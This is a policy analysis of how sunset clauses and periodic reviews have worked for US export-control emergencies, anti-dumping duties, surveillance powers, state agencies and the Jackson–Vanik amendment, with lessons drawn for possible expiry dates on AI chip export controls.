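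Committees in both houses cited Ford's action as an example of how presidents had stretched the 1917 act. Congress then limited that act to wartime and passed IEEPA for other emergencies. Under IEEPA, a president must declare a separate emergency for each use, in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The House committee wrote that emergencies "are by their nature rare and brief".

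Six years later the EAA expired, and President Reagan used IEEPA as Ford had used the older law. He declared that unrestricted foreign access to American goods and technology was an extraordinary threat "in light of the expiration" of the act. The new circumstance was Congress's failure to renew the act, since foreign demand for those goods already existed.

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists six emergencies of this kind.

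| Executive order | Declared | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12444 | 14 October 1983 | 20 December 1983 | about 2 months |
| 12470 | 30 March 1984 | 12 July 1985 | about 15 months |
| 12730 | 30 September 1990 | 30 September 1993 | 3 years |
| 12923 | 30 June 1994 | 19 August 1994 | 7 weeks |
| 12924 | 19 August 1994 | 4 April 2001 | about 6 years 8 months |
| 13222 | 17 August 2001 | still in force | more than 25 years |

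Congress renewed the act for short periods between emergencies, but the emergencies were still in force for about 28 of the 35 years from Reagan's first order to 2018, when Congress replaced the act. They also tended to last longer over time, as one would expect if members of Congress had learned that a lapse did little visible harm.

When President George W. Bush ended the 1994 emergency, he told Congress that it had dealt with a threat "caused by the lapse" of the EAA (Bush, in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Final Report on the National Emergency*). Four months later he declared another for the same reason. Under the EAA, controls ended by default if Congress did nothing, but in practice they continued under a different law.

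### Why renewal became routine

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 (NEA) also gives emergencies an expiry date. An emergency ends on its anniversary unless, in the previous 90 days, the president publishes a notice in the Federal Register and sends it to Congress. Trump (2017) cited this rule in *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Continuation of the National Emergency* when he extended the export-control emergency into its 17th year.

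This is a sunset clause, but the president who uses the power also decides whether to keep it. He needs no vote and does not have to show that the threat persists. The Federal Register notice *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2025) is a single paragraph plus a line ordering its publication. The 2021 and 2024 notices, under the same title, use almost identical words, and *International Trade Compliance Update* (2019) quotes much the same text from 2019.

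Presidents have renewed the 2001 emergency all 25 times, a rate of 100 per cent, which is above the 96 per cent break-even rate in the earlier example of annual votes.

Casey and colleagues suggest that emergencies last this long partly because a president who ends one usually also loses the authority to keep foreign assets frozen. To keep them frozen, he has to renew the emergency even if the original crisis is over. The first emergency under IEEPA, which President Carter declared during the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979, now serves mainly to settle who owns the former Shah's assets. Emergencies that did not involve sanctions have lasted about three years on average, compared with more than nine for all emergencies under the NEA.

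Presidents sometimes miss the deadline for renewing an emergency, but an expiry date has little force when they can correct the lapse with a late notice or a new declaration. An emergency that protected Russian assets linked to a uranium agreement expired in June 2012 because the White House did not publish a notice in time. President Obama declared a new one four days later. The Brennan Center notes that another emergency, over Iran's oil industry, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because of a late notice, but the government kept treating it as continuous.

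The NEA also contains a review clause, which requires each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency. By January 2024, neither house had ever met to consider such a vote for an emergency under IEEPA.

### Congress loses its majority veto

The NEA originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in both houses but not the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not use such "legislative vetoes" to undo executive decisions and had to pass a law instead. Congress amended the NEA in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

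Members who want to end an emergency against the president's wishes therefore need two-thirds of both houses. Both houses first voted to end an emergency in 2019, after President Trump declared one to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override him. Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency in 2023, but only because President Biden signed the resolution. That year the House also rejected five resolutions to end emergencies under IEEPA. They were the first such resolutions that members had ever introduced, and none concerned export controls.

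Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told Axios' *Trump's United States of Emergency* (2025) that, since *Chadha*, the main check on presidents has been "norms" and "self-restraint". She has proposed that an emergency end after six months unless Congress votes to renew it, and that none last more than five years, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019). A bill introduced in 2021 would have let an emergency last only 30 days without Congress's approval. But several of the reform bills exempt emergencies under IEEPA, so export controls would remain as easy to continue as before.

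### Forty-six emergencies in force

The Congressional Research Service has counted emergencies under IEEPA at intervals. The 2022 figures come from its report *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2022), and the later ones from Casey and colleagues.

| Date of count | Declared since 1977 | Still in force |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 67 | 37 |
| January 2024 | 69 | 39 |
| September 2025 | 77 | 46 |

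In about three and a half years, presidents declared ten emergencies and the number in force rose by nine. Emergencies have also become longer. Those declared in the 1980s lasted four years on average, and those from the 1990s lasted 11. Those from the 2000s had averaged 15 years by January 2024, and that figure will keep rising because many of them have not ended. The Iranian emergency entered its 47th year in November 2025.

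These numbers show that an annual expiry date does little when one official can renew the power alone. They are an imperfect measure of how many policies have outlived their purpose, because some old emergencies support sanctions that most members of Congress still want, and Congress has often ordered presidents to use IEEPA against particular countries or groups.

### What the lapses changed

Exporters still needed licences while the EAA was out of force, but the government's legal position was weaker. Courts had to decide, case by case, which parts of the expired act the president could revive by executive order.

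Courts mostly sided with the government in disputes over the lapsed Export Administration Act (EAA). In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld a conviction for attempting to break the export rules, although the EAA had expired and had never expressly made attempts a crime. When Sudan argued in 2005 that its designation as a state sponsor of terrorism was void because the act had lapsed, a district court replied that courts had consistently treated it as remaining in effect.

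The government did lose some cases. Also in 2005, a district court ruled in *United States v. Quinn* that the ban on conspiring to break the export rules had lapsed with the act. At the time, IEEPA did not mention conspiracy, so the president could not restore the ban by executive order. The ruling deprived prosecutors of a common charge against smuggling networks.

The EAA's expiry also put the confidentiality of licence applications in doubt. Applicants disclose their customers and products, and the Act let the government keep this information secret. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group, sued for access under the Freedom of Information Act, arguing that an expired statute could not justify withholding records. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against it in 2003, finding that Congress had known about the secrecy rules and meant to let presidents preserve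 them.

In 2010 the same court ruled that the president could not give it jurisdiction over appeals against Commerce Department penalties, because only Congress can give a court jurisdiction. The regulations, following the president's order, had required companies to appeal directly to that court. The judges refused to hear an appeal from a company called Micei, which had to start in a lower court instead.

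Congress gradually strengthened IEEPA, the emergency law used in place of the lapsed EAA. It extended IEEPA's penalties to attempted violations in 1996 and to conspiracy in 2007, two years after *Quinn*. The 2007 amendment also set the maximum civil penalty at $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and allowed criminal fines of up to $1 million and prison terms of up to 20 years. Each change made renewing the EAA less urgent, and by the end of 2007 Congress had gone six years without doing so.

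### From deadlock to a permanent statute

Congress tried to renew the export law, but in November 1990 President George H. W. Bush refused to sign the bill because it would have forced him to impose sanctions over chemical weapons. On the same day he issued his own order on chemical and biological weapons under IEEPA. He could reject the bill without losing the export regulations because the emergency he had declared in September already kept them in force.

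Congress came closest to replacing the lapsed Act in 2001, when the Senate passed a new Export Administration Act by 85 votes to 14 on 6 September, less than three weeks after the old one had expired. In the House, members who put exports first disagreed with those on the Armed Services Committee, who wanted tighter rules and a larger role for the Defense Department, and the bill never came to a vote. Both sides could accept this outcome because exporters kept a system they knew and defence hawks kept the controls.

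The deadlock ended in 2018, when Congress included ECRA in the annual defence bill, the same route that supporters of the AI OVERWATCH Act are now trying. ECRA passed with a companion law on foreign investment, when both parties were worried about Chinese companies acquiring American technology. It repealed nearly all of the EAA and gave the export regulations a permanent basis, without the kind of expiry date that Congress had spent decades working around.

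Even that did not end the 2001 emergency. ECRA left sections 11A, 11B and 11C of the EAA in place. They provide for sanctions on foreign companies that violate multilateral export controls or help to spread missiles or chemical and biological weapons. Congress told the president to carry out these sections under IEEPA, which requires a national emergency. The August 2025 notice gives this as the reason for renewing the emergency.

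The president renewed the emergency again in August 2026, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2026) records. The emergency is now in its 26th year, and the official threat is still the expiry of an act that Congress has mostly repealed. Congress could end this arrangement by moving the three remaining sections into ECRA, but there has been little reason to do so because the annual notice takes almost no effort.

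### A failed sunset or a deadlocked Congress?

One reading of this history is that the sunset failed because the president had another power available. The other is that most politicians still wanted the controls and disagreed only about the details, so the president was carrying out what Congress wanted.

Good evidence supports the second reading. Congress kept renewing the act for short periods, strengthened the penalties under IEEPA and eventually made the controls permanent. No one introduced a resolution to end the export-control emergency even in 2023, when members challenged five others. The 85 votes in the Senate suggest that almost any straightforward choice between some controls and none would have gone the same way. Congressional silence is weaker evidence, because after *Chadha* an opponent needed two-thirds of both houses to defeat the president, and few politicians spend effort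 on a vote they expect to lose.

But IEEPA also helps explain the deadlock. If the controls themselves had been about to end in 2001, the two sides in the House would have faced strong pressure to compromise, or at least to extend the old act for another year. Emergency powers removed that pressure, so the sunset lost much of its value as a date for reviewing the evidence.

The EAA is therefore a poor test of whether a sunset can end a control that has lost support, because these controls never lost it. Its expiry date also covered the whole system, so opponents of a particular control never got a separate vote on it. No president was likely to let every restriction on sensitive technology lapse just because Congress could not agree on a bill. But the history is strong evidence that an expiry date does not force a decision when the president can continue the policy by other means.

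The effect can be large. Let *s* be the probability that the president keeps an expired control in force under another power. With *T* the years between votes and *w* the chance of renewal, as before, and nobody seeking repeal in between, the control lasts on average

*T* / [(1 − *w*)(1 − *s*)]

years, counting each rescue as another full term. With a five-year sunset and an even chance of renewal, that is 10 years if the president has no substitute. If he steps in nine times out of ten, it is 100 years, four times as long as the permanent control in the earlier example.

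A substitute power is also useful because the president can restore a necessary chip control the same day if Congress accidentally lets it lapse. The benefit depends on whether he restores only the controls that are still needed. Presidents kept the export regulations in force as a whole in all six emergencies, so the EAA's history doesn't show how selective they would be if a single control lapsed.

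IEEPA would probably still work as a substitute legal basis for chip controls. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in February 2026 by holding that it does not authorise tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). But IEEPA expressly allows the president to prohibit the "exportation" of property in which a foreigner has an interest, which would cover most sales of chips to China. It is less certain that IEEPA covers model weights. The act exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 two federal courts relied partly on that exemption to block restrictions on the video app TikTok. Another court accepted in 2008 that software subject to export controls falls outside the exemption.

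An administration that wanted to keep chip controls after a sunset might not need an emergency because, as with the RESTRICT Act, BIS could keep refusing licences under ECRA. With either law available, controls would end on the expiry date only if the president agreed, so he would have much the same discretion he has now.

Congress could prevent this by forbidding the president to reimpose an expired control under ECRA or IEEPA. But then he could not respond quickly if AI progress suddenly accelerated after the control had lapsed. A compromise, based on the 2021 proposal for emergencies, would let him restore the control for 30 days and require a vote in Congress to keep it longer. Members would vote on a single control without having to agree on a new export law, which they failed to do for most of the time the EAA existed.

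## Do scheduled reviews end restrictions? Evidence from tariffs, surveillance powers and public agencies

The United States has reviewed hundreds of import duties separately since 1998. These reviews are better evidence of how often a single restriction ends when its review is due than the history of the Export Administration Act, which does not show this.

Officials can end a restriction, amend it or renew it unchanged. A renewal rate alone doesn't distinguish amendment from unchanged renewal, even though an amendment may correct most of a policy's faults.

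### Anti-dumping duties after five years

An anti-dumping duty is an extra tariff on imports sold at less than fair value, and a countervailing duty is one that offsets a foreign subsidy. Governments used to be able to keep these duties for as long as they liked. At the end of 1994, 32 American anti-dumping measures from before 1980 were still in force, and nobody had reassessed whether the industries they protected still needed them.

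The Uruguay Round of trade talks, which created the World Trade Organization (WTO), introduced a five-year limit on duties against dumped or subsidized imports. The US International Trade Commission (USITC) is an independent agency that judges whether imports harm American industries. Its *Import Injury Investigations* explains how the limit works in the United States. The Commerce Department must revoke a duty after five years unless both agencies find grounds to keep it. Commerce has to find that dumping or subsidies would probably continue or recur, and the USITC has to find the same about material injury to the industry. In fiscal 2020 the USITC began 31 reviews covering 71 duty orders.

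The Cato Institute, a think tank that campaigns for free trade, used official records to count the results of every American anti-dumping review from July 1998 to May 2005. It also counted reviews in Canada and the European Union that began between 1998 and 2004.

| Reviews | Number | Duties revoked | Share revoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, no domestic producer wanted the duty kept | 80 | 80 | 100 per cent |
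| US, a domestic producer wanted it kept | 255 | 61 | 24 per cent |
| US, all reviews | 335 | 141 | 42 per cent |
| Canada | 85 | 40 | 47 per cent |
| European Union | 82 | 36 | 44 per cent |

The five-year limit reliably removed duties that nobody defended. When a producer did defend a duty, it survived about three times in four, just below the 80 per cent break-even rate in the earlier example of a five-year sunset. Cato contrasts the 24 per cent of defended duties that ended with higher removal rates in Canada and Europe. That comparison is fair only if the foreign figures also leave out undefended duties, because the overall American rate is almost as high as theirs.

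These figures cover only the first seven years of reviews, when officials were also working through a backlog of old duties. Some of the industries behind those duties may have shrunk or disappeared, which would make undefended cases unusually common. A high renewal rate also does not prove that officials kept needless duties, because some industries would have suffered without them.

The way Commerce decides is better evidence of a problem. It found that dumping was likely to continue or recur in all 255 contested cases. Under its guidelines, it normally reaches that conclusion if dumping continued under the duty, if imports stopped, or if dumping stopped and imports fell sharply. To avoid that finding, an exporter has to stop dumping and still sell at least as much as before, which usually means raising prices without losing customers. Commerce therefore treats the normal effect of a duty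 as evidence that the duty is still needed. Officials reviewing chip controls could make the same mistake if they took a fall in legal sales to China as proof that the controls should stay.

The USITC looks at more evidence, but it still has to make a forecast. In April 2005 its commissioners voted four to two to keep the 1999 duties on hot-rolled steel from Brazil, Japan and Russia. The American steel industry had merged, shed much of its pension burden and made record profits in 2004. The commissioners agreed on these facts but made different forecasts. The majority thought 2004 had been an unusually good year and that Chinese mills would soon meet China's own demand, which would send other countries' steel back to the United States. The dissenters thought the industry had changed for good and that Chinese demand would keep growing. Congress would face a similar problem with a five-year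 chip control, because members would have to predict what China would do without it.

Buzard (2017), in *Temporary Trade Barriers*, finds in a theoretical model of renewal politics that protection is more likely to continue as an industry becomes more profitable, although a profitable industry should need less protection. In South Korea, by contrast, duties tended to end sooner when growth and employment were strong, though less so in the steel industry.

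A duty that producers keep defending can last for decades. If contested duties always had the same chance of renewal, they would last about 21 years on average, or 25 if each cycle took six years. Most American decisions did come in the sixth year. *How Long are Five Years?* examines all 21 jurisdictions that have imposed more than 50 anti-dumping duties and finds that most start the next five-year period only when the review ends. In 2001 the US Commerce Department imposed duties on steel reinforcing bars from eight countries. It revoked the Korean duty in 2007, but the other seven came up for review again in November 2023 (Commerce Department, 2024).

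### What the five-year rule changed abroad

*Anti-Dumping Sunset Reviews* (de Melo, Cadot and Tumurchudur, 2007) examined whether the WTO rule made a difference in countries that used anti-dumping duties between 1979 and 2005. Each additional measure raised the number of revocations five years later by an estimated 0 to 0.02 before the WTO agreement and by 0.45 after it. Measures covered by the agreement also lasted less time on average.

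This is the strongest evidence here that a review date can end restrictions. But when the study compared measures covered by the agreement with those outside it, the results suggested that governments had complied at least partly by choice. Much of the change also came from small and new users of such duties rather than the large traditional ones. A deadline may therefore have the least effect where an industry and its officials have had the longest time to get used to protection.

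Foreign relations also affect how long duties last. *The Impact of PTAs on the Duration of Antidumping Protection* (Prusa and Zhu, 2021) finds that duties last for significantly less time between countries that have a preferential trade agreement, after accounting for the effect of such agreements on which duties governments impose in the first place.

*The Aftermath of Anti-Dumping* (Silberberger, Slany and colleagues, 2021) finds that trade does not fully recover after a duty ends. *The Enforcement and Revocation Dynamics of Five-Year Reviews in Agricultural Trade* (Chen and Steinbach, 2025) covers American farm and food imports from 1998 to 2019. It finds that the decision to keep or revoke a duty had no clear effect on imports by itself, though changes in the duty rate did. A count of revoked duties may therefore overstate how far reviews undo the duties' effects on trade.

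### One request kept the China tariffs alive

The tariffs that President Trump imposed on Chinese goods in 2018 were also due to end by default. He used Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative act against unfair foreign practices. The main complaint was that China pressed American companies to hand over technology.

Under the act, such tariffs end after four years unless someone asks in writing, during the last 60 days, for them to continue. Only the original petitioner or a representative of a domestic industry that benefits from the tariffs can make this request. This case had no petitioner because the government had opened it itself, so only the protected industries could ask. Importers who paid the tariffs could comment in the review but could not make the tariffs expire.

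Producers made the necessary requests in 2022, so the Trade Representative had to review the tariffs. The law set no deadline for finishing, and the tariffs stayed in force throughout the review, which ended in May 2024. Officials ended none of the tariffs, kept most rates unchanged and raised those on about $18 billion of imports. The tariff on Chinese electric vehicles rose from 25 to 100 per cent, and that on semiconductors from 25 to 50 per cent.

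The review acknowledged that most economic studies had found a small overall loss to the American economy and gains for the most protected industries. It justified keeping the tariffs on the grounds that China had not abandoned many of the practices they were meant to stop. That may have been a sound judgment, but it made the tariffs' limited success a reason to extend them.

One case is not enough to estimate a renewal rate. But the procedure was a weak sunset clause, because one interested company or trade association could replace automatic expiry with an open-ended review.

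### Eight deadlines for surveillance powers

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act and gave sixteen of its surveillance powers an end date. One was Section 215, which let the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) obtain business records with an order from a secret court. In 2008 Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, also with an end date. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies use American phone and internet companies to collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The agencies also pick up messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners.

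The table treats a run of short extensions as part of the deadline that prompted them.

| Deadline | Powers | What Congress did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | Sixteen Patriot Act powers | Made 14 permanent, set new dates for two, and added safeguards | Amendment |
| 2009–11 | Section 215 and two related powers | Renewed them in steps until 2015 | Unchanged renewal |
| 2012 | Section 702 | Renewed it for five years | Unchanged renewal |
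| 2015 | Section 215 and two related powers | Let them lapse briefly, then banned bulk collection | Amendment |
| 2017–18 | Section 702 | Renewed it for six years with limited new rules on FBI searches | Amendment |
| 2019–20 | Section 215 and two related powers | Extended them for three months, then let them lapse | Ending |
| 2023–24 | Section 702 | Renewed it for two years with more rules | Amendment |
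| 2026 | Section 702 | Extended it twice, then let it lapse | Lapse, but collection continues |

Congress amended these powers at four of the eight deadlines, renewed them unchanged at two and let them lapse at two. Eight related decisions by one legislature are too few to give a reliable rate, but unchanged renewal was clearly not automatic, whereas it has been for the export-control emergency, which comes up for renewal every year.

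Amendments can narrow a power, but they can also widen it or make it permanent. In 2006 Congress made 14 powers permanent, which ended scheduled votes on them. In 2024 it added rules for searches but widened the range of companies that must help with collection under Section 702. A proposal to require a warrant before officials search for Americans' messages failed in the House that year in a 212–212 tie.

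The history of Section 215 suggests that a deadline achieves more when legislators and the public have new information. The government secretly used the power to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, and Congress renewed it unchanged before the programme became public. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the programme, and in May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise it. The Senate leadership wanted to renew the power unchanged but could not, and the power expired the following month. Congress restored it only with a ban on bulk collection. The leak and the ruling made reform likely, and the deadline helped reformers because the power their opponents wanted to keep would lapse if Congress did nothing.

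In 2020 the House and Senate passed different versions of another renewal, Trump threatened a veto, and Section 215 lapsed. The FBI could still use it in investigations that had already begun, but otherwise had to rely on a narrower law from before 2001. The National Security Agency had already abandoned the smaller phone-records programme that Congress allowed in 2015, which removed one of the main reasons for renewal.

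### How Section 702 lapsed

Section 702 was due for renewal again on 20 April 2026. Republican leaders in the House failed to pass either a five-year renewal or the 18-month renewal that Trump had demanded. Congress extended the power only until 30 April, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported.

On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal. The bill would add criminal penalties for abuse and require the FBI to justify searches about Americans in writing, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The next day Congress extended the law by another 45 days, with a House vote of 261 to 111, according to Michigan Public (2026). Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reported that, in return for the extension, Senator Ron Wyden secured a promise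 that the government would declassify a secret court opinion within 15 days.

That concession may have been worth little. *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an advocacy piece in Homeland Security Newswire, later accused the government of still hiding a ruling that criticised how agencies searched Americans' messages. If this was the opinion Wyden had been promised, reformers got no new rule from the short extension and still lacked the evidence they needed to argue for one.

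On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the House bill. Democrats then declined to support any extension while Bill Pulte, a housing official with no known national security experience, remained Trump's choice for acting director of national intelligence. The House rejected a temporary extension by 218 votes to 198, with 19 Republicans and nearly all Democrats against it, according to AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, although Congress had found no new evidence that the programme was unnecessary. The government said more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relied on it.

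The lapse has changed little so far because a secret court approves the collection once a year and the law lets each approval run its full term. Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* quotes an American Civil Liberties Union lawyer who said Congress had planned for exactly this situation. Companies that refuse to hand over messages risk a fine of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Jay Clayton, the new director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in collection. The current approval ends on 17 March 2027, when inaction would start to have serious effects.

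This grace period lets Congress miss a deadline without immediately losing a useful power, but it also removes much of the pressure to settle the dispute. A chip control could work similarly, with licence requirements staying in force for nine months after the law expired. That would reduce the risk of an accidental lapse.

The administration wants Section 702 renewed before Democrats take control of Congress in January. A Democratic Congress would probably demand stronger warrant rules, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026). As of mid-November, negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal in the annual defence bill, and the power had still not been restored in early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

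### How often agencies and programmes die

Texas has had a sunset law for public agencies since 1977. Most state agencies come up for renewal, usually every 12 years. A commission with its own staff first reviews each agency and recommends changes, which the legislature can include in the renewal bill. Texas has abolished about 40 agencies outright and merged or transferred around 50 more, but most survive with new rules. It is unclear from these totals how many agencies would have closed or changed without a deadline.

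Texas had a dispute similar to the one over Pulte. In 2017 the legislature ended its session without passing the bill that would have continued the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors. Nobody seriously wanted to stop licensing doctors, but the lieutenant governor had used the bill as leverage over property taxes and access to public toilets. The governor had to call a special session to save the board.

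Studies of agencies without a scheduled review give a rough baseline. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of the 175 federal agencies that existed in 1923 still existed in 1973, a loss of about one in 300 each year. But because he compared only those two dates, he missed every agency that the government created after 1923 and closed before 1973.

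David Lewis corrected for this in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) by following federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 62 per cent had ended by 1997. The two studies define and sample agencies differently, and an agency can disappear while another takes over its work, so neither gives a reliable estimate of how often policies end.

Lewis also found that agencies were more likely to close after political control changed. In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell found that federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003 were more likely to end or shrink as the party balance in Congress moved away from what it was when they were created. Neither study isolates the effect of a sunset clause, but both suggest that a review is more likely to end a policy if it comes soon after a change of power, whether or not the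 evidence supports ending it.

### Which designs produce endings and amendments

Policies that continue only on request end when nobody asks to keep them. Chip controls are unlikely to end this way, because their supporters in government and industry would probably ask for renewal every time. The 24 per cent termination rate for contested duties is therefore a better guide than the overall 42 per cent.

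The outcome of a review also depends on who decides. Commerce supported continuation in all 255 contested reviews, but the USITC opposed it in 61 of them. The two agencies answer different questions, so independence may not explain the whole gap. Still, if Commerce had decided alone, every contested duty would have survived. This is an argument for requiring a second finding on chip controls from a body outside Commerce.

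Amendments are easier to win when legislators can vote on one power at a time. Reform groups oppose putting the renewal of Section 702 in the defence bill because members would have to accept it or reject the whole bill, with no separate vote on a warrant requirement. If Congress passed chip controls in the defence bill and later renewed them the same way, members might never have to decide whether the forecast behind the controls still held.

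Cato proposes that every anti-dumping duty end automatically after five years, without a review. For the next year, an industry could get the duty back within 45 days if the USITC made a preliminary finding of injury. Officials could then observe what happened without the duty instead of having to predict it. This approach suits steel better than AI chips, because chips shipped during a lapse cannot be recovered.

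## Why some trade restrictions outlive their reason: Jackson–Vanik and the Cuba embargo

The Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974 and the embargo on Cuba, which dates from 1962, both grew out of the Cold War and are still in force. Congress has never set an end date for either. The president must make a decision about each one every year, but that decision cannot end the restriction. Under Jackson–Vanik he renews exemptions, so the restriction would become stricter if he did nothing. For Cuba he renews one of several legal powers behind the embargo, and the others would continue without it.

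### Tariffs and the right to emigrate

In August 1972 the Soviet Union began charging emigrants for the higher education they had received free. The fee could reach tens of thousands of dollars and fell mainly on Jews who wanted to leave for Israel or the United States. The United States and the Soviet Union were then negotiating a trade agreement that would give Soviet goods the tariff rates the United States charges most countries, known as normal trade relations. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed to make those rates depend on free emigration. Pregelj (2005), in *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment*, notes that the Soviet Union had stopped charging the fee by late 1972. Congress passed the amendment anyway, since the Soviet Union still restricted emigration in other ways.

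The Jackson–Vanik amendment applies to most countries that were communist when it passed. A country loses normal tariff rates if it denies its citizens the right to emigrate or charges them more than a nominal fee to leave. It also loses access to American export credits and guarantees, and cannot make a trade agreement with the United States.

The president can suspend these penalties by finding that a country complies with the emigration rules, but he must repeat the finding every six months. He can also waive the rules for a year at a time if he tells Congress that the waiver will substantially promote free emigration. Either step lets the country's goods enter at normal rates if Congress has approved a trade agreement with it. But the country stays under the amendment until Congress passes a law to release it.

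Congress can overturn a waiver or a finding of compliance, but it has never done so. Between 1975 and 1984 members introduced 14 resolutions against waivers for Romania, China and Hungary, and all failed. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the House voted against China's waiver in 1990, 1991 and 1992, but the Senate never agreed. As of 2005, no member had tried to overturn a finding.

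These votes soon had little to do with emigration. Opponents of China's waiver complained about forced labour, religious freedom, the trade deficit, weapons proliferation and the exchange rate. Opponents of Vietnam's waiver also raised the fate of American soldiers missing since the war.

### Russia's eighteen-year wait

Russia received normal tariffs under a Jackson–Vanik waiver in June 1992, and from September 1994 the president found it fully compliant with the amendment. The Congressional Research Service's *Permanent Normal Trade Relations (PNTR) Status for Russia and U.S.-Russian Economic Ties* (2013) reports that Congress barely opposed the renewals. Russian leaders kept asking for a full release from the amendment and were particularly annoyed when Ukraine got one in 2006.

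Russia's entry into the WTO finally gave Congress a reason to act. WTO members must grant each other normal tariffs without conditions, which the United States could not do for a country under Jackson–Vanik. So when Russia joined on 22 August 2012, after 19 years of negotiations, the United States had to opt out of applying WTO rules to trade between the two countries. American companies risked losing many of the concessions Russia had made to join. The House voted 365 to 43 in November to release Russia from Jackson–Vanik, the Senate agreed by 92 to 4 in December, and President Obama signed the law on 14 December.

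Congress had adopted Jackson–Vanik to help Soviet Jews emigrate, but when it released Russia from the restriction, it used the same law to address other human rights and trade concerns. The Magnitsky Act, part of that law, imposed sanctions on people linked to the imprisonment and death of Sergei Magnitsky, a Russian lawyer. The law also required officials to report every year on the rule of law in Russia and on its compliance with WTO commitments, including those on food safety and intellectual property. Russian food-safety rules had cut American poultry exports to Russia by almost 70 per cent between 2009 and the end of 2011.

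After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States suspended Russia's normal trade status, which it had made permanent ten years earlier. This weakens the argument for keeping an old restriction as insurance in case relations get worse.

### Who got out, and how long it took

Presidents have found 17 countries compliant, counting Czechoslovakia as one. The table combines Pregelj's dates with later ones from the Congressional Research Service.

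| Country | First found compliant | Released by Congress | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia | October 1991 | April 1992 | 6 months |
| Romania | May 1995 | November 1996 | 1.5 years |
| Hungary | October 1989 | April 1992 | 2.5 years |
| Albania, Kyrgyzstan | December 1997 | June 2000 | 2.6 years |
| Mongolia | September 1996 | July 1999 | 2.8 years |
| Bulgaria | June 1993 | October 1996 | 3.3 years |
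| Georgia | June 1997 | December 2000 | 3.6 years |
| Armenia | June 1997 | January 2005 | 7.6 years |
| Ukraine | June 1997 | 2006 | about 9 years |
| Moldova | June 1997 | December 2012 | 15.5 years |
| Russia | September 1994 | December 2012 | 18 years |
| Azerbaijan | June 1997 | Not released | 29 years so far |
| Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan | December 1997 | Not released | 29 years so far |

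Congress released eight of the 17 countries within five years. During those years, a compliant country had roughly a 12 per cent chance of release each year, but after that the chance fell to about 3 per cent. It fell partly because the countries with the strongest support in Washington left first. Still, the earlier comparison of permanent and expiring controls assumed that an unjustified control is equally likely to be repealed every year. If the chance falls with age, as it did here, a permanent control that survives its first few years will last longer than that comparison implies.

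Compliance with Jackson–Vanik did not determine which countries were released from it. China was never found compliant, yet it gained permanent normal trade relations in January 2002, just after it joined the WTO. Kazakhstan has complied since 1997 and has belonged to the WTO since 2015, but it still lacks that status. The obvious difference between the two is how much American companies stood to gain.

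The amendment also still applies to Belarus, Cuba and North Korea, none of which receives normal US tariff rates. Belarus lost its waiver over its part in the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment and Permanent Normal Trade Relations* (2023). Turkmenistan relies on a yearly waiver because the United States withdrew its finding of compliance in 2003.

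### A restriction with almost no defenders

Hardly anyone in Washington defends applying the Jackson–Vanik amendment to Central Asia. IANS's *US eyes Cold War trade repeal in Central Asia* reports that a Democratic congressman and the State Department's senior official for the region agreed at a House hearing in February 2026 that it was a relic. Two Republican senators, Jim Risch and Steve Daines, have sponsored a bill to lift it, according to The Astana Times' *US Congress Moves to Repeal Jackson-Vanik, Expand Trade with Central Asia*. Kemelova's *US Lawmaker Urges End to Cold War-Era Trade Restrictions on Kazakhstan* (2026) reports that in September another Democrat, Jimmy Panetta, called repeal a huge symbolic step "at a very low cost". Members of Congress have introduced similar bills since 2001, but none had got out of committee by the end of 2023.

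Fakti.bg's *The US cannot lift trade restrictions with Kazakhstan imposed during the USSR* quotes Jeff Ehrlich, head of the American Chamber of Commerce in Kazakhstan, as saying that almost no one supports the law, but "there is no critical mass in Congress to repeal it", because members are busy with questions of war and peace. Repeal would also change little in the short term, since Central Asian goods already enter at normal rates. Few people therefore have a reason to use a week of the Senate's time on it.

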